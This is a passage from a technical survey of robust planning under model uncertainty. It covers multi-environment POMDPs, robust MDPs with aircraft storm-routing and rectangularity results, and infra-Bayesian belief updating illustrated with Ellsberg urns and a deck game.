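Let α(i) be the score of policy α in environment i. Nature looks for the belief b that leaves the agent with the lowest possible average v:

minimise v, subject to: sum over i of b(i) · α(i) ≤ v for every policy α.

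The agent looks for the probabilities y that give the highest guarantee v:

maximise v, subject to: sum over α of y(α) · α(i) ≥ v for every environment i.

Both are linear programs, meaning that they optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints, and fast software can solve them. They always have the same optimal v, which is the minimax equality from the previous section. In the example, nature gives each expert a weight of 1/2, and no policy then averages more than 13. The agent uses the third policy with probability 5/8 and the fourth with probability 3/8, which earns 13 whichever expert is right. Neither policy is the best one for A or for B. Tossing a coin between the best policy for A and the best policy for B would guarantee only 10.

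The experts have to score outcomes on one scale, as the same example shows. Suppose B counts in units half as large, so every entry in B's column doubles. The cautious agent now uses the third policy with probability 5/6 and the first with probability 1/6. In the old units, its result if B is right falls from 13 to 8.3. A Bayesian with even weights shifts towards B instead and picks the fourth policy, because B's larger numbers now dominate the average. Bovy and colleagues warn that a robust policy may favour an expert who uses large rewards. That is true when the large numbers are losses, but when they are positive scores, as here, the policy favours that expert less.

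### Searching from the worst belief

The linear programs need a list of policies, but a POMDP usually has far too many to write down. AB-HSVI, the algorithm of Bovy and colleagues, builds the list gradually. AB stands for "adversarial belief", and HSVI for heuristic search value iteration, an established method for single POMDPs. For each belief, HSVI keeps a lower bound on the value, based on policies it has already found, and an optimistic upper bound.

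1. Begin with the policies that repeat one action forever.
2. Solve nature's linear program for the policies found so far, which gives the worst belief.
3. Search forward from that belief. At each step, take the action with the highest upper bound and follow the observation that leads to the widest gap between the bounds. Update both bounds along the way, which adds new policies.
4. Return to step 2, unless the gap at the worst belief is already small enough.

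Ordinary HSVI starts every search from one fixed belief and guarantees accuracy only at that belief. AB-HSVI changes the starting belief whenever nature's best choice changes. If it runs out of time, its lower bound is still a valid guarantee, because the agent's linear program gives a mixture of known policies that achieves that bound.

### Results for birds and rocks

Bovy and colleagues tested the program on randomly generated bird problems instead of the Kimberley problem itself. The experts in each problem rank the actions differently, and the program had an hour per problem. Many of the problems were easy. Of 100 generated in one format, only 35 took longer than 30 seconds. The results below are for three actions and three experts. A gap is the distance left between the bounds after an hour.

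| Population levels | Experts disagree about actions | About surveys | About both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.3 in 59 s | 70.4 in 85 s | 69.6 in 2,039 s |
| 4 | 63.9, gap 19.6 | 73.5, gap 2.5 | 56.0, gap 28.6 |
| 5 | 35.6, gap 6.8 | 36.0, gap 5.3 | 35.8, gap 6.8 |

The program finished within an hour on five of the seven problem sizes tested when the experts disagreed only about surveys, on two when they disagreed only about actions, and on one when they disagreed about both.

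The other test, RockSample, is a standard POMDP problem. A robot moves around a grid with rocks at known positions. Sampling a good rock earns 10 points and sampling a bad one loses 10. The robot can check a rock from a distance, with an accuracy that depends on how far away it is. In the usual version, each rock is good with probability 1/2. Bovy and colleagues instead fix the number of good rocks and make each possible arrangement an environment. With one good rock on a 3 × 3 grid, the results were:

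| Environments | Value when the robot knows the environment | Lowest value when it assumes the wrong one | Worst-case value | Time for the separate models | Time for the robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.3 to 17.7 | −1.4 | 15.6 | 20 s | 42 s |
| 3 | 15.9 to 17.6 | −0.9 | 14.2 | 44 s | 775 s |
| 4 | 17.2 to 18.1 | −1.4 | 14.4 | 44 s | 2,841 s |

The robust policy scores a few points lower than a robot that knows where the good rock is, but it avoids the collapse that follows a wrong assumption. Computing it took about 2, 18 and 65 times as long as solving the separate models, and with five environments the program didn't finish within the hour.

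The program also took longer when the evidence was farther away. On a 4 × 4 grid with two rocks, it took 131 seconds when the rocks were next to the robot's starting point and 1,589 seconds when they were in far corners.

RockSample can also be written as one POMDP with an unknown initial state. In five of seven comparisons, the version with a list of environments was faster. Bovy and colleagues suggest that the program can skip everything about an environment as soon as its weight reaches zero, so it benefits from the shrinking of the consistent set K. (The main text of their paper reports the opposite result, but the timings in its appendix support this one.)

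### Faster programs and weaker guarantees

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues) gives a faster exact method for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The method records each policy as a list of scores, one per environment, and discards any policy that another matches or beats in every environment. It solved a seven-step RockSample problem in 154 seconds, while the program of Bovy and colleagues, set to allow no error, didn't finish in an hour. It also solved a five-step problem with 35 environments in 13 minutes. The longest task it solved had seven steps, which would be a short programme for a threatened bird.

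A planner can handle much longer lists of models if it doesn't have to find the best policy. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) restricts the agent to a fixed number of memory states. Its program finds the environment in which the current policy does worst, adjusts the policy's probabilities to improve its result there, and repeats. An adjustment that helps in one environment can do damage in another, so the guarantee may drop from one round to the next, and the program returns the best policy it has found. It handled problems with more than 100,000 environments because it finds the worst one by using what the models have in common, without checking them one at a time.

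*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) replaces the adjustment step with a neural network trained on the worst environments found so far. The method then extracts a small controller that imitates the network, because a program can calculate the exact worst-case value of the controller but not of the network. Both methods give a guarantee that holds for every model on the list, but neither shows how much better another policy could be.

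### What disagreement adds to the difficulty

As the previous section reported, exact planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete both for one POMDP and for a list of them. The finch problem with its prior is in the same class, so agreeing on weights doesn't put the managers' problem in an easier complexity class. The proof in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* uses the fact that an agent facing n environments never needs to mix more than n deterministic policies. Each policy's scores in the n environments are the coordinates of a point, and mixing policies means averaging their points. A theorem of Carathéodory on such averages implies that n points are enough to reach the best guarantee. An algorithm can then work through these policies one action at a time and keep only their scores.

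Planning is only NP-complete when the agent observes nothing, and Bovy and colleagues proved in 2026 that the same holds when transitions and observations are deterministic. In both cases, a solver can guess n policies with short descriptions and use a linear program to check whether some mixture of them meets the target.

Disagreement about observations alone can make planning as hard as in the general case. Suppose that each expert's model gives the agent a complete view of the state, and the experts agree on how the states change but not on which label belongs to which state. With one expert this is an ordinary MDP, which is in P, but with several it is PSPACE-complete. An exception is when a survey reveals either the exact state or nothing, and the experts disagree only about its success rate, which each expert takes to be the same in every state. More information never hurts the agent,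 so it can plan for the expert who gives the lowest rate.

Restricting the agent's memory widens the gap between planning for one model and planning for several. Suppose an agent sees nothing, acts twice, and remembers only which step it is on. In environment 1 it wins by choosing action a both times, and in environment 2 by choosing action b both times. An agent with memory can toss a coin once and repeat the resulting action, which wins with probability 1/2 in either environment. Without memory, it has to toss a separate coin at each step. If it chooses a with probability p at the first step and q at the second, it wins with probability pq in environment 1 and (1 − p)(1 − q) in environment 2. The highest probability of winning it can guarantee is 1/4.

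The planner now has to solve inequalities that contain products of unknown probabilities. Deciding whether such inequalities have a real solution is the defining problem of the complexity class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE. For agents that see only the current observation and the time, planning is NP-complete in a single POMDP but ∃ℝ-complete with a list of POMDPs. Extra memory can make planning easier. If the agent observes nothing, the problem becomes NP-complete again once there are at least as many memory states as environments, because the agent can then remember which of the n policies it drew.

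### The case against a prior

Chadès and colleagues gave each expert a weight of 1/4, and their policy started with fire and grazing management because two experts recommended it. If they had consulted only one of those two, that opinion would have had a third of the weight instead of half. By contrast, adding a near-copy of a model to the list barely changes the worst-case value. Finch managers get only one observation a year, which weakens the usual defence of a rough prior, that evidence eventually outweighs it. Six years of wrong measures is a long time for a small population. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* adds that a good average under an arbitrary prior can hide a very poor result in one of the models.

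The statistician Abraham Wald gave the worst-case rule its modern form in the 1940s. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he described inference as a game against nature and considered it reasonable to minimise the largest expected loss when no prior is known. The rule provides a guarantee that holds whatever nature does, without assuming that nature is hostile.

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that sensible people don't always act on a single probability distribution. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4:

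| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Exactly 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | Exactly 2/3 |

Many people choose bets 1 and 4. No single probability for black can explain both choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. Both choices make sense if people compare the bets by their lowest chance of winning.

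Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed axioms for this behaviour in 1989. Under one of them, which captures the appeal of hedging, someone who is indifferent between two options never minds mixing them. They proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if they had a set of priors and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the set contains every possible prior, this is the worst-case rule used above, and if it contains only one, it is the Bayesian rule. The set can also fall between these extremes. For example, finch managers might insist that each of the four experts gets a weight of at least 0.1, which makes a policy's score 40% of its plain average plus 60% of its worst result.

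### The case for a prior

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives the Bayesian rule from axioms about rational preference. Anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if they assigned one probability to each event and maximised expected utility. The most important axiom here is the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball loses under both bet 1 and bet 2, and wins under both bet 3 and bet 4. Without the yellow balls, bets 1 and 3 are identical, and so are bets 2 and 4, so someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should also prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

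A defender of Ellsberg's choices can answer that the yellow balls do matter, because they determine which bet has known odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep only a weaker version of Savage's requirement. Bayesians reply that a common preference may still be a mistake, and that people who reject the sure-thing principle may want to abandon their own plans halfway through. This problem comes up again in the section on infra-Bayesianism.

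Another argument for using a prior comes from Wald's complete-class theorems. A policy is *admissible* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. By these theorems, every admissible policy is optimal for some prior if the list of environments is finite and mild technical conditions hold. A cautious planner who picks an admissible policy therefore already behaves like a Bayesian, and might as well choose the prior openly.

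But the theorems show only that a prior matching the cautious policy exists, not that the planner has any reason to believe it. In the example with experts A and B, that prior gives A a weight of 1/2. After B changes units, the weight rises to 5/6, although nobody has learned anything about finches.

Practitioners' biggest worry about the worst-case rule is that one implausible model can determine the policy. Suppose a fifth expert thinks the finch population will stay in the low state whatever the managers do. Under the scoring used by Chadès and colleagues, doing nothing in that state earns 0 points a year and every other action earns −5. If the population starts low, a policy that does nothing while it stays low never scores below 0 in any of the five models. Any policy that might intervene in a population that has always been low has a negative expected score in the fifth model. Under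 the worst-case rule, the managers should therefore leave the finches alone, even if the other four experts are confident that intervention can save them. A Bayesian who gives the fifth expert a weight of 0.01 would count the wasted effort as a loss of at most 0.05 points a year and would intervene.

Defenders of the worst-case rule can reply that the managers should list the fifth model only if they take it seriously. That is fair, but it brings back a crude form of prior in which each model is either included or excluded. Judging policies by regret, which a later section covers, would reduce the fifth expert's influence, because no policy achieves much in that model. A set of priors in the style of Gilboa and Schmeidler could cap the expert's weight at, for example, 0.05, but the managers would then have to justify that number.

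In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley also prefers sets of probabilities to a single one when uncertainty is severe, and warns that precise figures can lead people to optimise on weak evidence. But Bradley doubts that rationality always picks out one best action, and thinks it may only rule some options out. On that view, the finch managers could reasonably start with either fire and grazing management or nesting boxes, since each is best according to at least one expert.

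## Routing aircraft around storms: when the model may change at every step

The finch managers had a short list of models, and the true one stayed the same every year. Operations researchers more often start with transition probabilities estimated from records and plan for the worst values within the margin of error. To keep the calculation manageable, they usually let those values change at every step. The result is called a robust MDP. Satia and Lave studied such models in 1973, and the modern theory comes from two 2005 articles. One is *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005), and the other grew out of the technical report *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002).

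### A storm across the direct route

Weather caused about 80% of air traffic delay in the United States in June 2000 and June 2001. Dispatchers chose routes three to four hours ahead and treated a predicted storm zone as closed airspace, although the forecasts had a false alarm rate of 0.75. *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, instead lets the aircraft head towards the zone and turn away later if it has to.

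In their simulation, the destination is 360 nautical miles away, or 45 minutes in a straight line. A predicted storm zone, 8 miles deep and 384 miles wide, lies across the route. A weather report arrives every 15 minutes, and the pilot knows for certain whether there is a storm anywhere within 15 minutes' flight. The parts of the model are:

- **State:** the aircraft's position and, for each zone, whether it has a storm now. With m zones there are 2ᵐ storm patterns, so the method suits problems with up to about ten zones.
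- **Action:** the point to fly to before the next report.
- **Cost:** the distance flown, with a prohibitive charge for crossing a storm.

Between reports, a storm may clear or a new one may form. In the records used for the simulation, 80 of 100 storms were still there 15 minutes later, and a storm formed in 25 of 100 clear intervals. The best estimates are therefore a probability of 0.8 that a storm persists and 0.25 that one forms.

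The uncertainty set contains every transition matrix that makes these records reasonably likely. If Nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded changes from storm pattern i to storm pattern j, a matrix with entries pᵢⱼ belongs to the set when

sum over i and j of Nᵢⱼ · log pᵢⱼ ≥ β.

The sum is largest at the recorded frequencies, and lowering β makes the set bigger. A standard large-sample approximation gives the β for a desired confidence level. With these counts, the 95% set allows a persistence probability between about 0.69 and 0.89, and a formation probability between about 0.16 and 0.36.

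### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary planner works backwards from the destination and picks the action with the lowest expected cost in each state. A robust planner does the same with the least favourable probabilities:

Vₜ(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + max over p in P(s, a) of ( sum over s′ of p(s′) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ) ].

Here c(s, a) is the cost of this step, P(s, a) is the set of permitted distributions for the next state, and Vₜ₊₁(s′) is the worst-case expected cost from s′ onwards. If the agent maximizes rewards instead of minimizing costs, min and max swap.

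Suppose the zone is clear. Flying straight will leave 30 minutes of flight if the zone is still clear at the next report and 70 if a storm has formed. Turning slightly now will leave 42 minutes either way. At the estimated storm probability of 0.25, flying straight averages 40 minutes, so the ordinary planner flies straight. The robust planner uses 0.36, which raises that average to 44.4 minutes, so it turns.

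The only added computation is the inner maximisation, which Nilim and colleagues reduce to a search over a single number. Their robust program took 8.32 seconds, and the ordinary one took 3.83. If P(s, a) is a list of K distributions, the planner can try each of them, which multiplies the computation by K.

| Strategy | Delay as a share of the direct flight time |
|---|---|
| Avoid the predicted zone completely | 51.5% |
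| Ordinary MDP, probabilities exactly right | 8.02% |
| Ordinary MDP, probabilities wrong | At least 25.1% |
| Robust MDP, probabilities wrong | Almost 10 points less than the ordinary MDP |

The first three delays are about 23, 4 and 11 minutes. Nilim and colleagues write "almost 10% less delay" for the last row, but they state their other differences in percentage points of flight time, so they probably mean a saving of four or five minutes. These figures all come from one simulated storm, so I would not read much into their exact values.

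Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated problems about when to stop a process. With sets at 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one when the estimates were right, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. The two policies seemed to differ in only a few critical states.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is valid only if nature can combine these distributions freely, an assumption called rectangularity. Iyengar describes it as a form of independence, in which nature's choice at one state and action does not limit its later choices. The worst case for the whole journey then consists of the worst next step followed by the worst remainder, so the planner can compute the remainder first.

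There are two common versions. In an (s, a)-rectangular model, nature chooses after seeing the agent's action, so randomising gains the agent nothing. In an s-rectangular model, nature knows the probability of each action but has to choose one model for all the actions in that state before the agent draws its action. Randomising can then help, as it did with the blind levers. The best probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two states and rewards of 0 and 1 in which the agent has to choose one action with probability √3 − 1.

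In the (s, a)-rectangular case, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the time. The agent doesn't have to store a consistent set or a belief, so planning takes far less computation than in an MEMDP.

The storm data do not produce a rectangular set. The bound β applies to the sum over all the records, so a persistence probability of 0.89 uses the whole allowance, and the formation probability must stay at 0.25. Nilim and colleagues instead give each row of the matrix the full allowance, so their planner guards against 0.89 and 0.36 together. Only a set at about 99.75% confidence would include that pair. Iyengar complained that Nilim and El Ghaoui's first report on the method had overlooked the importance of rectangularity.

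### What free combination costs

Suppose an aircraft has to pass through two gaps in a line of storms, and both must be open when it arrives. The forecasters have two models of the front:

| | First gap open | Second gap open | Both open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Nature chooses at each gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The aircraft gets through both gaps with probability 0.45 under either model. A planner that lets nature choose the model at each gap can guarantee only 0.25. That guarantee is still valid, since nature could choose the same model twice, but it can lead to a bad decision. If another route succeeds with probability 0.3 under both models, the robust planner takes it, even though the route through the gaps is more likely to succeed under either model.

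The model in this example doesn't have to change over time, because the pair (0.5, 0.5) is a fixed model, though not one of the forecasters' two. The loss comes from ignoring the link between the steps.

Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, prove a similar result for infinite-horizon problems with discounted costs. If nature can combine its choices freely, it gains nothing by also changing them over time, because even an agent that knows the worst combination can do no better against it than by following the robust policy. Iyengar remarks that an agent facing a fixed model should not limit itself to policies that ignore its history. Learning may well improve the agent's results under milder models, but it cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

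The deck game with unlimited draws loses much more. With one deck throughout, the agent can guarantee a success rate as near to 1 as it likes. Now let nature choose between the two decks again at every step:

- If nature chooses for each state, before the agent draws its action, the agent can guarantee only 1/2. Whatever cards it has seen, nature can pick the deck that makes the likelier guess wrong, and a fair coin is the best defence.
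- If nature chooses for each state and action, the guarantee is 0. Nature waits for the guess and then picks the other deck.

In both cases, the agent learns nothing in one state about the next. A hundred draws with twice as many 1s as 2s are good evidence about the deck nature used for them, but nature may use the other deck for the guess. Likewise, the lookout beside the two paths becomes useless, because the hole can be in the other path by the time the agent sets off.

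The figure of 1/2 depends on nature choosing a deck afresh at each visit. If nature had to keep one deck for each state, the agent could draw repeatedly from the same state, work out which deck applied there, and guess correctly with probability close to 1. The figure of 0 holds either way, because free combination adds to the list a fixed model in which both guesses lose.

Grand-Clément has an example in which the agent earns rewards along the way. It is essentially the lever problem with repeated pulls: one action leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth nothing, and the agent then returns to the start. Two models disagree about which action is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

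| How nature chooses | Best guaranteed total |
|---|---|
| One model for the whole run | 4.29 |
| Again at each state | 2.37 |
| Again at each state and action | 0 |

Against a fixed model, the agent chooses by coin toss once, sees the result, and makes the right choice from then on. A policy that depends only on the current state must choose by coin toss every time, and it earns 2.37 even when the model is fixed.

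### When nature really does choose again

The stepwise model is sometimes a fair description, as when an opponent may respond to each move or conditions may change so quickly that yesterday's observations are out of date. Iyengar compares two routing problems with uncertain delays. In a road network, a driver takes so long to return to a junction that the traffic may have changed. In a data network, the next packet may arrive soon enough to face the same delays. Letting the model change at every step is therefore more reasonable for the road network than for the data network. It is also often reasonable for short tasks that never revisit a state, provided that the uncertainty at each step has a separate cause. The two gaps don't meet that condition because they belong to the same front.

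A version of Ellsberg's urn shows how badly the assumption can fail. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, but a rectangular model allows one urn for the announcement and a different one for the final colour. If the number of blue balls can be anything from 0 to 60, the computed chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. Iyengar calls the implied prior "very counterintuitive".

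Whether to let the storm model change at every step probably depends on what the planner is unsure about. If the probabilities may differ from one hour to the next, that favours letting the model change. If the uncertainty comes only from short records, the true probabilities are fixed and letting the model change is a convenience. Nilim and El Ghaoui estimate their sets on the assumption that the probabilities are fixed, remark that the corresponding game "seems to be hard to solve", and solve the version with changing probabilities as an approximation. Raskin and Sankur object that such guarantees tend to be overly pessimistic because they ignore what the agent could learn from its history, and they introduced MEMDPs partly to avoid this.

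The objection is weaker if the agent would not learn anyway. Iyengar proves that when a policy depends only on the current state, a fixed model can hurt it as much as a changing one, as long as nature can combine its choices freely.

### Keeping the steps linked

The obvious remedy is to keep the links between states, but this can make even evaluating a given policy NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which the agent has no choices. It moves around a network, starting at home, and earns a point whenever it is at home. Nature sets the move probabilities to keep it away. In the uncertainty set, the probabilities of moves into each place must add up to 1, and so must those of moves out of it. With n places, the average time between visits home therefore cannot exceed n steps.

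Nature can push the score down to its lower bound, 1/(1 − γⁿ), only if it can send the agent through every place exactly once before returning it to the start. Deciding whether a network allows such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. Without the rule about incoming moves, nature could set each place's probabilities separately, and a standard calculation would find the worst score quickly.

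Grand-Clément also shows that when the sets are linked, there may be no single policy that is best for every distribution over starting states. Building a plan from its best continuations may therefore fail, and the same problem arises in infra-Bayesianism. Rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that rules out these problems.

Some links are easier to handle than others. One type of set, nicknamed "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often the probabilities may depart from their estimates. If the estimate for each gap is 0.9 and only one of them can drop to 0.5, the guarantee is 0.45 again. Another type limits the total departure across all states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness proof does not apply to sets of this second type, and gives algorithms for evaluating a policy against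 them that clearly beat brute force in its tests. The planner still has to find a good policy to evaluate.

Uncertainty about costs can bring the links back. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the planner faces a finite list of possible cost functions, even if the transition probabilities are (s, a)-rectangular. In the proof, each cost function makes a different transition model the worst one. Nature must choose one cost function for the whole run, which in effect fixes the transition model too, so the planner again faces a list of complete environments.

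### Shrinking the set with data

More records make the set smaller, so planning for the worst case sacrifices less performance. If the storm data covered 10,000 intervals of each type instead of 100, the 95% range for persistence would narrow from 0.69–0.89 to about 0.79–0.81. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier paper with the same main title as Grand-Clément's notes, builds the set from a history of observations so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then looks for the policy with the best worst case. With at least that probability, the policy will perform no worse than its worst case over the set.

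An aircraft can also rerun the program with updated records after each weather report, but the plan it follows between reports doesn't account for these later updates. The finch managers' formula assigned value to actions that would help them learn. But in the robust Bellman equation, P(s, a) is the same whatever the agent has observed, so the equation assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is to make that set smaller later.

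### Certain success

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, ask when an agent can reach its goal with probability 1 even though nature chooses again after every action. Their algorithm for reachability works roughly as follows:

1. Find the states from which the agent has a positive chance of reaching the target, whatever nature does.
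2. From all the other states, nature can keep the agent away from the target forever. Delete them, along with any state from which nature can force a positive chance of entering them.
3. Repeat on what is left until there is nothing more to delete. The agent can reach the target almost surely from the states that remain.

The algorithm needs only to distinguish which probabilities nature can reduce to zero and which it can make positive, not their exact values. Suppose an aircraft with unlimited fuel circles in front of the storm until it clears. The probability that the storm clears between one report and the next is never below 0.11, so the probability that it is still there after 40 reports is under 1% and keeps falling towards zero. The aircraft therefore gets through almost surely, as it would with any other lower limit above zero.

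The lower limit on the chance that the storm ends matters. If nature could choose any positive chance at each step, it could choose 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, and the storm would last forever with probability 1/2. Asadi and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the sets are compact, which here means that they include their own limits.

When the model may change at every step, almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide, as they do in an ordinary MDP. They can differ in an MEMDP, where the environment is fixed and the planner can gather evidence about it. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for the usual kinds of uncertainty set, whereas almost-sure reachability in an MEMDP is PSPACE-complete. For parity objectives, it is also polynomial if the number of priorities is fixed, and only slightly slower than polynomial otherwise. An earlier method translates the problem into a game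 with finitely many moves, which can increase the number of states exponentially.

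## Infra-Bayesianism: planning consistently over time and allowing for a truth outside the list

In the deck game with one draw, a maximin agent can do worse by choosing its guess after seeing the card than by planning beforehand. Its best plan is to guess the environment whose number matches the card. This guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, because two thirds of the cards are 1s in environment 1 and 2s in environment 2. If the agent instead draws a 1 without a plan, both decks remain possible and each guess is certain to lose with one of them, so under maximin it tosses a coin, as it would after a 2. This guarantees only a 1/2 chance of winning, even though the agent used the same rule and the card was useful evidence.

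Splitting the original plan's chance of winning by the card drawn shows where the loss comes from:

| | Draws a 1 and wins | Draws a 2 and wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Environment 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

An opponent who must choose the deck before the draw can make the plan fail on one card only by letting it succeed on the other. An agent that plans again after the draw looks at only one column, so the opponent can choose the deck that makes the guess wrong, and the plan's success on the other card no longer counts. Repeating maximin after each observation therefore amounts to letting the opponent choose the deck after seeing the card.

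A Bayesian doesn't have this problem because averages add up across the columns, so the best action after each card is also part of the best overall plan. Economists call this property dynamic consistency. The lowest results don't add up this way. Here they are 0 for each column but 2/3 for the total.

The reversal also occurs without randomising. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses an urn like Ellsberg's, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. The agent thinks the probability of red is between 1/4 and 5/12. It prefers a bet on "red or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to a bet on "black or yellow", which might win with probability only 7/12. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. If the agent updates every probability in its range by Bayes' rule, black now has a probability of at least 4/9 and red of at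 least 3/7, so it switches to the bet on "black or yellow".

### Commit, restrict the set or change the update

The simplest remedy is to choose a whole policy at the start and never reconsider it. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that this works but leaves the agent with no way to update. The agent has to decide in advance how to respond to every possible history.

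In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) restrict the set of priors instead. They prove that an agent who applies maximin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the next observation with other priors' beliefs after it. This applies the rectangularity of robust MDPs to beliefs.

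Any set is contained in a smallest rectangular set, which in the deck game is very large. The probability of drawing a 1 can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, and after either card, the probability of environment 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. Because these probabilities can be combined freely, the deck can always be the one for which the drawn card is the wrong guess. The best plan before the draw is therefore to toss a coin, as it was when nature could choose the deck again at each state. The agent is now consistent, but only because it gives up the guarantee of 2/3 before the draw instead of after it.

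Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency may be limiting. Hanany and Klibanoff object that Epstein and Schneider's remedy rules out Ellsberg's pattern of choices if someone may announce whether the ball is yellow. Those choices depend on what a yellow ball would have paid, which an agent that reasons backwards from the announcement cannot take into account.

The third option is to change the update. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) studies a maximum likelihood rule, which keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability. This works well in the deck game, because a 1 leaves only environment 1 and the agent guesses 1 as planned. It fails with the urn, where the announcement "not yellow" leaves only the prior with the most red balls. The agent then bets on red even when yellow pays nothing and it had planned to bet on black.

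Hanany and Klibanoff let the update depend on the plan. If yellow wins, the agent keeps the priors under which red is now at least as likely as black, and if yellow loses, it keeps those under which black is at least as likely as red. They show that this dependence is sometimes unavoidable. If the agent may also choose a fixed payment of 19/36 whenever the ball isn't yellow, the sets of beliefs that preserve the two plans no longer overlap, so no rule based only on the announcement can preserve both.

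### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel, who writes as Diffractor, keep all the candidates and store more about each of them. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), explain why a set of probability distributions is not enough for a consistent update. Each candidate also needs a weight and an offset, which start at 1 and 0. An action's score in an environment is

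score = weight · (expected reward from here on) + offset,

and the agent chooses the action whose lowest score is best. After an observation, the two numbers change as follows:

- new weight = old weight · probability of the observation
- new offset = old offset + old weight · (sum over the other possible observations of their probability times what the plan would have earned after them)

The weight is the likelihood that Bayes' rule uses. The offset is the value of the branches not taken. In the deck game, suppose the agent draws a 1 and had planned to guess 2 after drawing a 2. In environment 1, a 2 had probability 1/3 and the guess would have been wrong, so the offset is 0. In environment 2, a 2 had probability 2/3 and the guess would have been right, so the offset is 2/3.

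| | Weight | Offset | Score of "guess 1" | Score of "guess 2" | Score of a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Environment 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Lowest | | | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Guessing 1 guarantees 2/3, as in the original plan. The scores are those of complete policies. The "guess 1" column contains the results of "guess the card drawn", and the "guess 2" column contains those of "always guess 2". The agent is comparing the same totals as before the draw, so it has no reason to change its mind. In the game with uneven decks, the same calculation after a 2 is drawn again gives the mixture that guesses 1 with probability 3/23.

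Using the weights without the offsets would make matters worse. "Guess 1" would score 2/3 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2, while "guess 2" would score 0 in environment 1 and 1/3 in environment 2. The agent would then guess 1 only a third of the time, because the card makes environment 2 less likely, which lowers the scores there, and a maximin agent maximizes its lowest expected score. An agent that followed this rule after either card would win with probability 4/9, which is worse than a coin toss.

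Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which only the offset matters. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The coin is fair in both environments, so seeing heads is no evidence about which one the agent is in. After heads, an agent that ignores what would have happened after tails would regard the two answers as equally good. But if the agent had planned to say "tails" after tails, its offsets are 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now guarantees an expected total of only 0.25, while saying "tails" guarantees 0.5.

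The update requires a plan for the branches that did not happen, and a bad plan for those branches can change the best action in the branch that did. Suppose the agent in the deck game would have guessed 1 after seeing a 2. After seeing a 1, its offsets are 1/3 and 0, and it should guess 2, which guarantees 1/3. This is the best it can do given its mistake, because guessing 1 would make its full plan "always guess 1", which guarantees nothing.

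The last step rescales the numbers so that a guaranteed reward of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 scores 1, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In the deck game, this turns the weights into 1 and 1/2 and the offsets into 0 and 1. With a single environment, the whole procedure reduces to ordinary conditioning. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper with an equivalent rule, stated in terms of preferences between actions, and sees the link to reinforcement learning as the main novelty.

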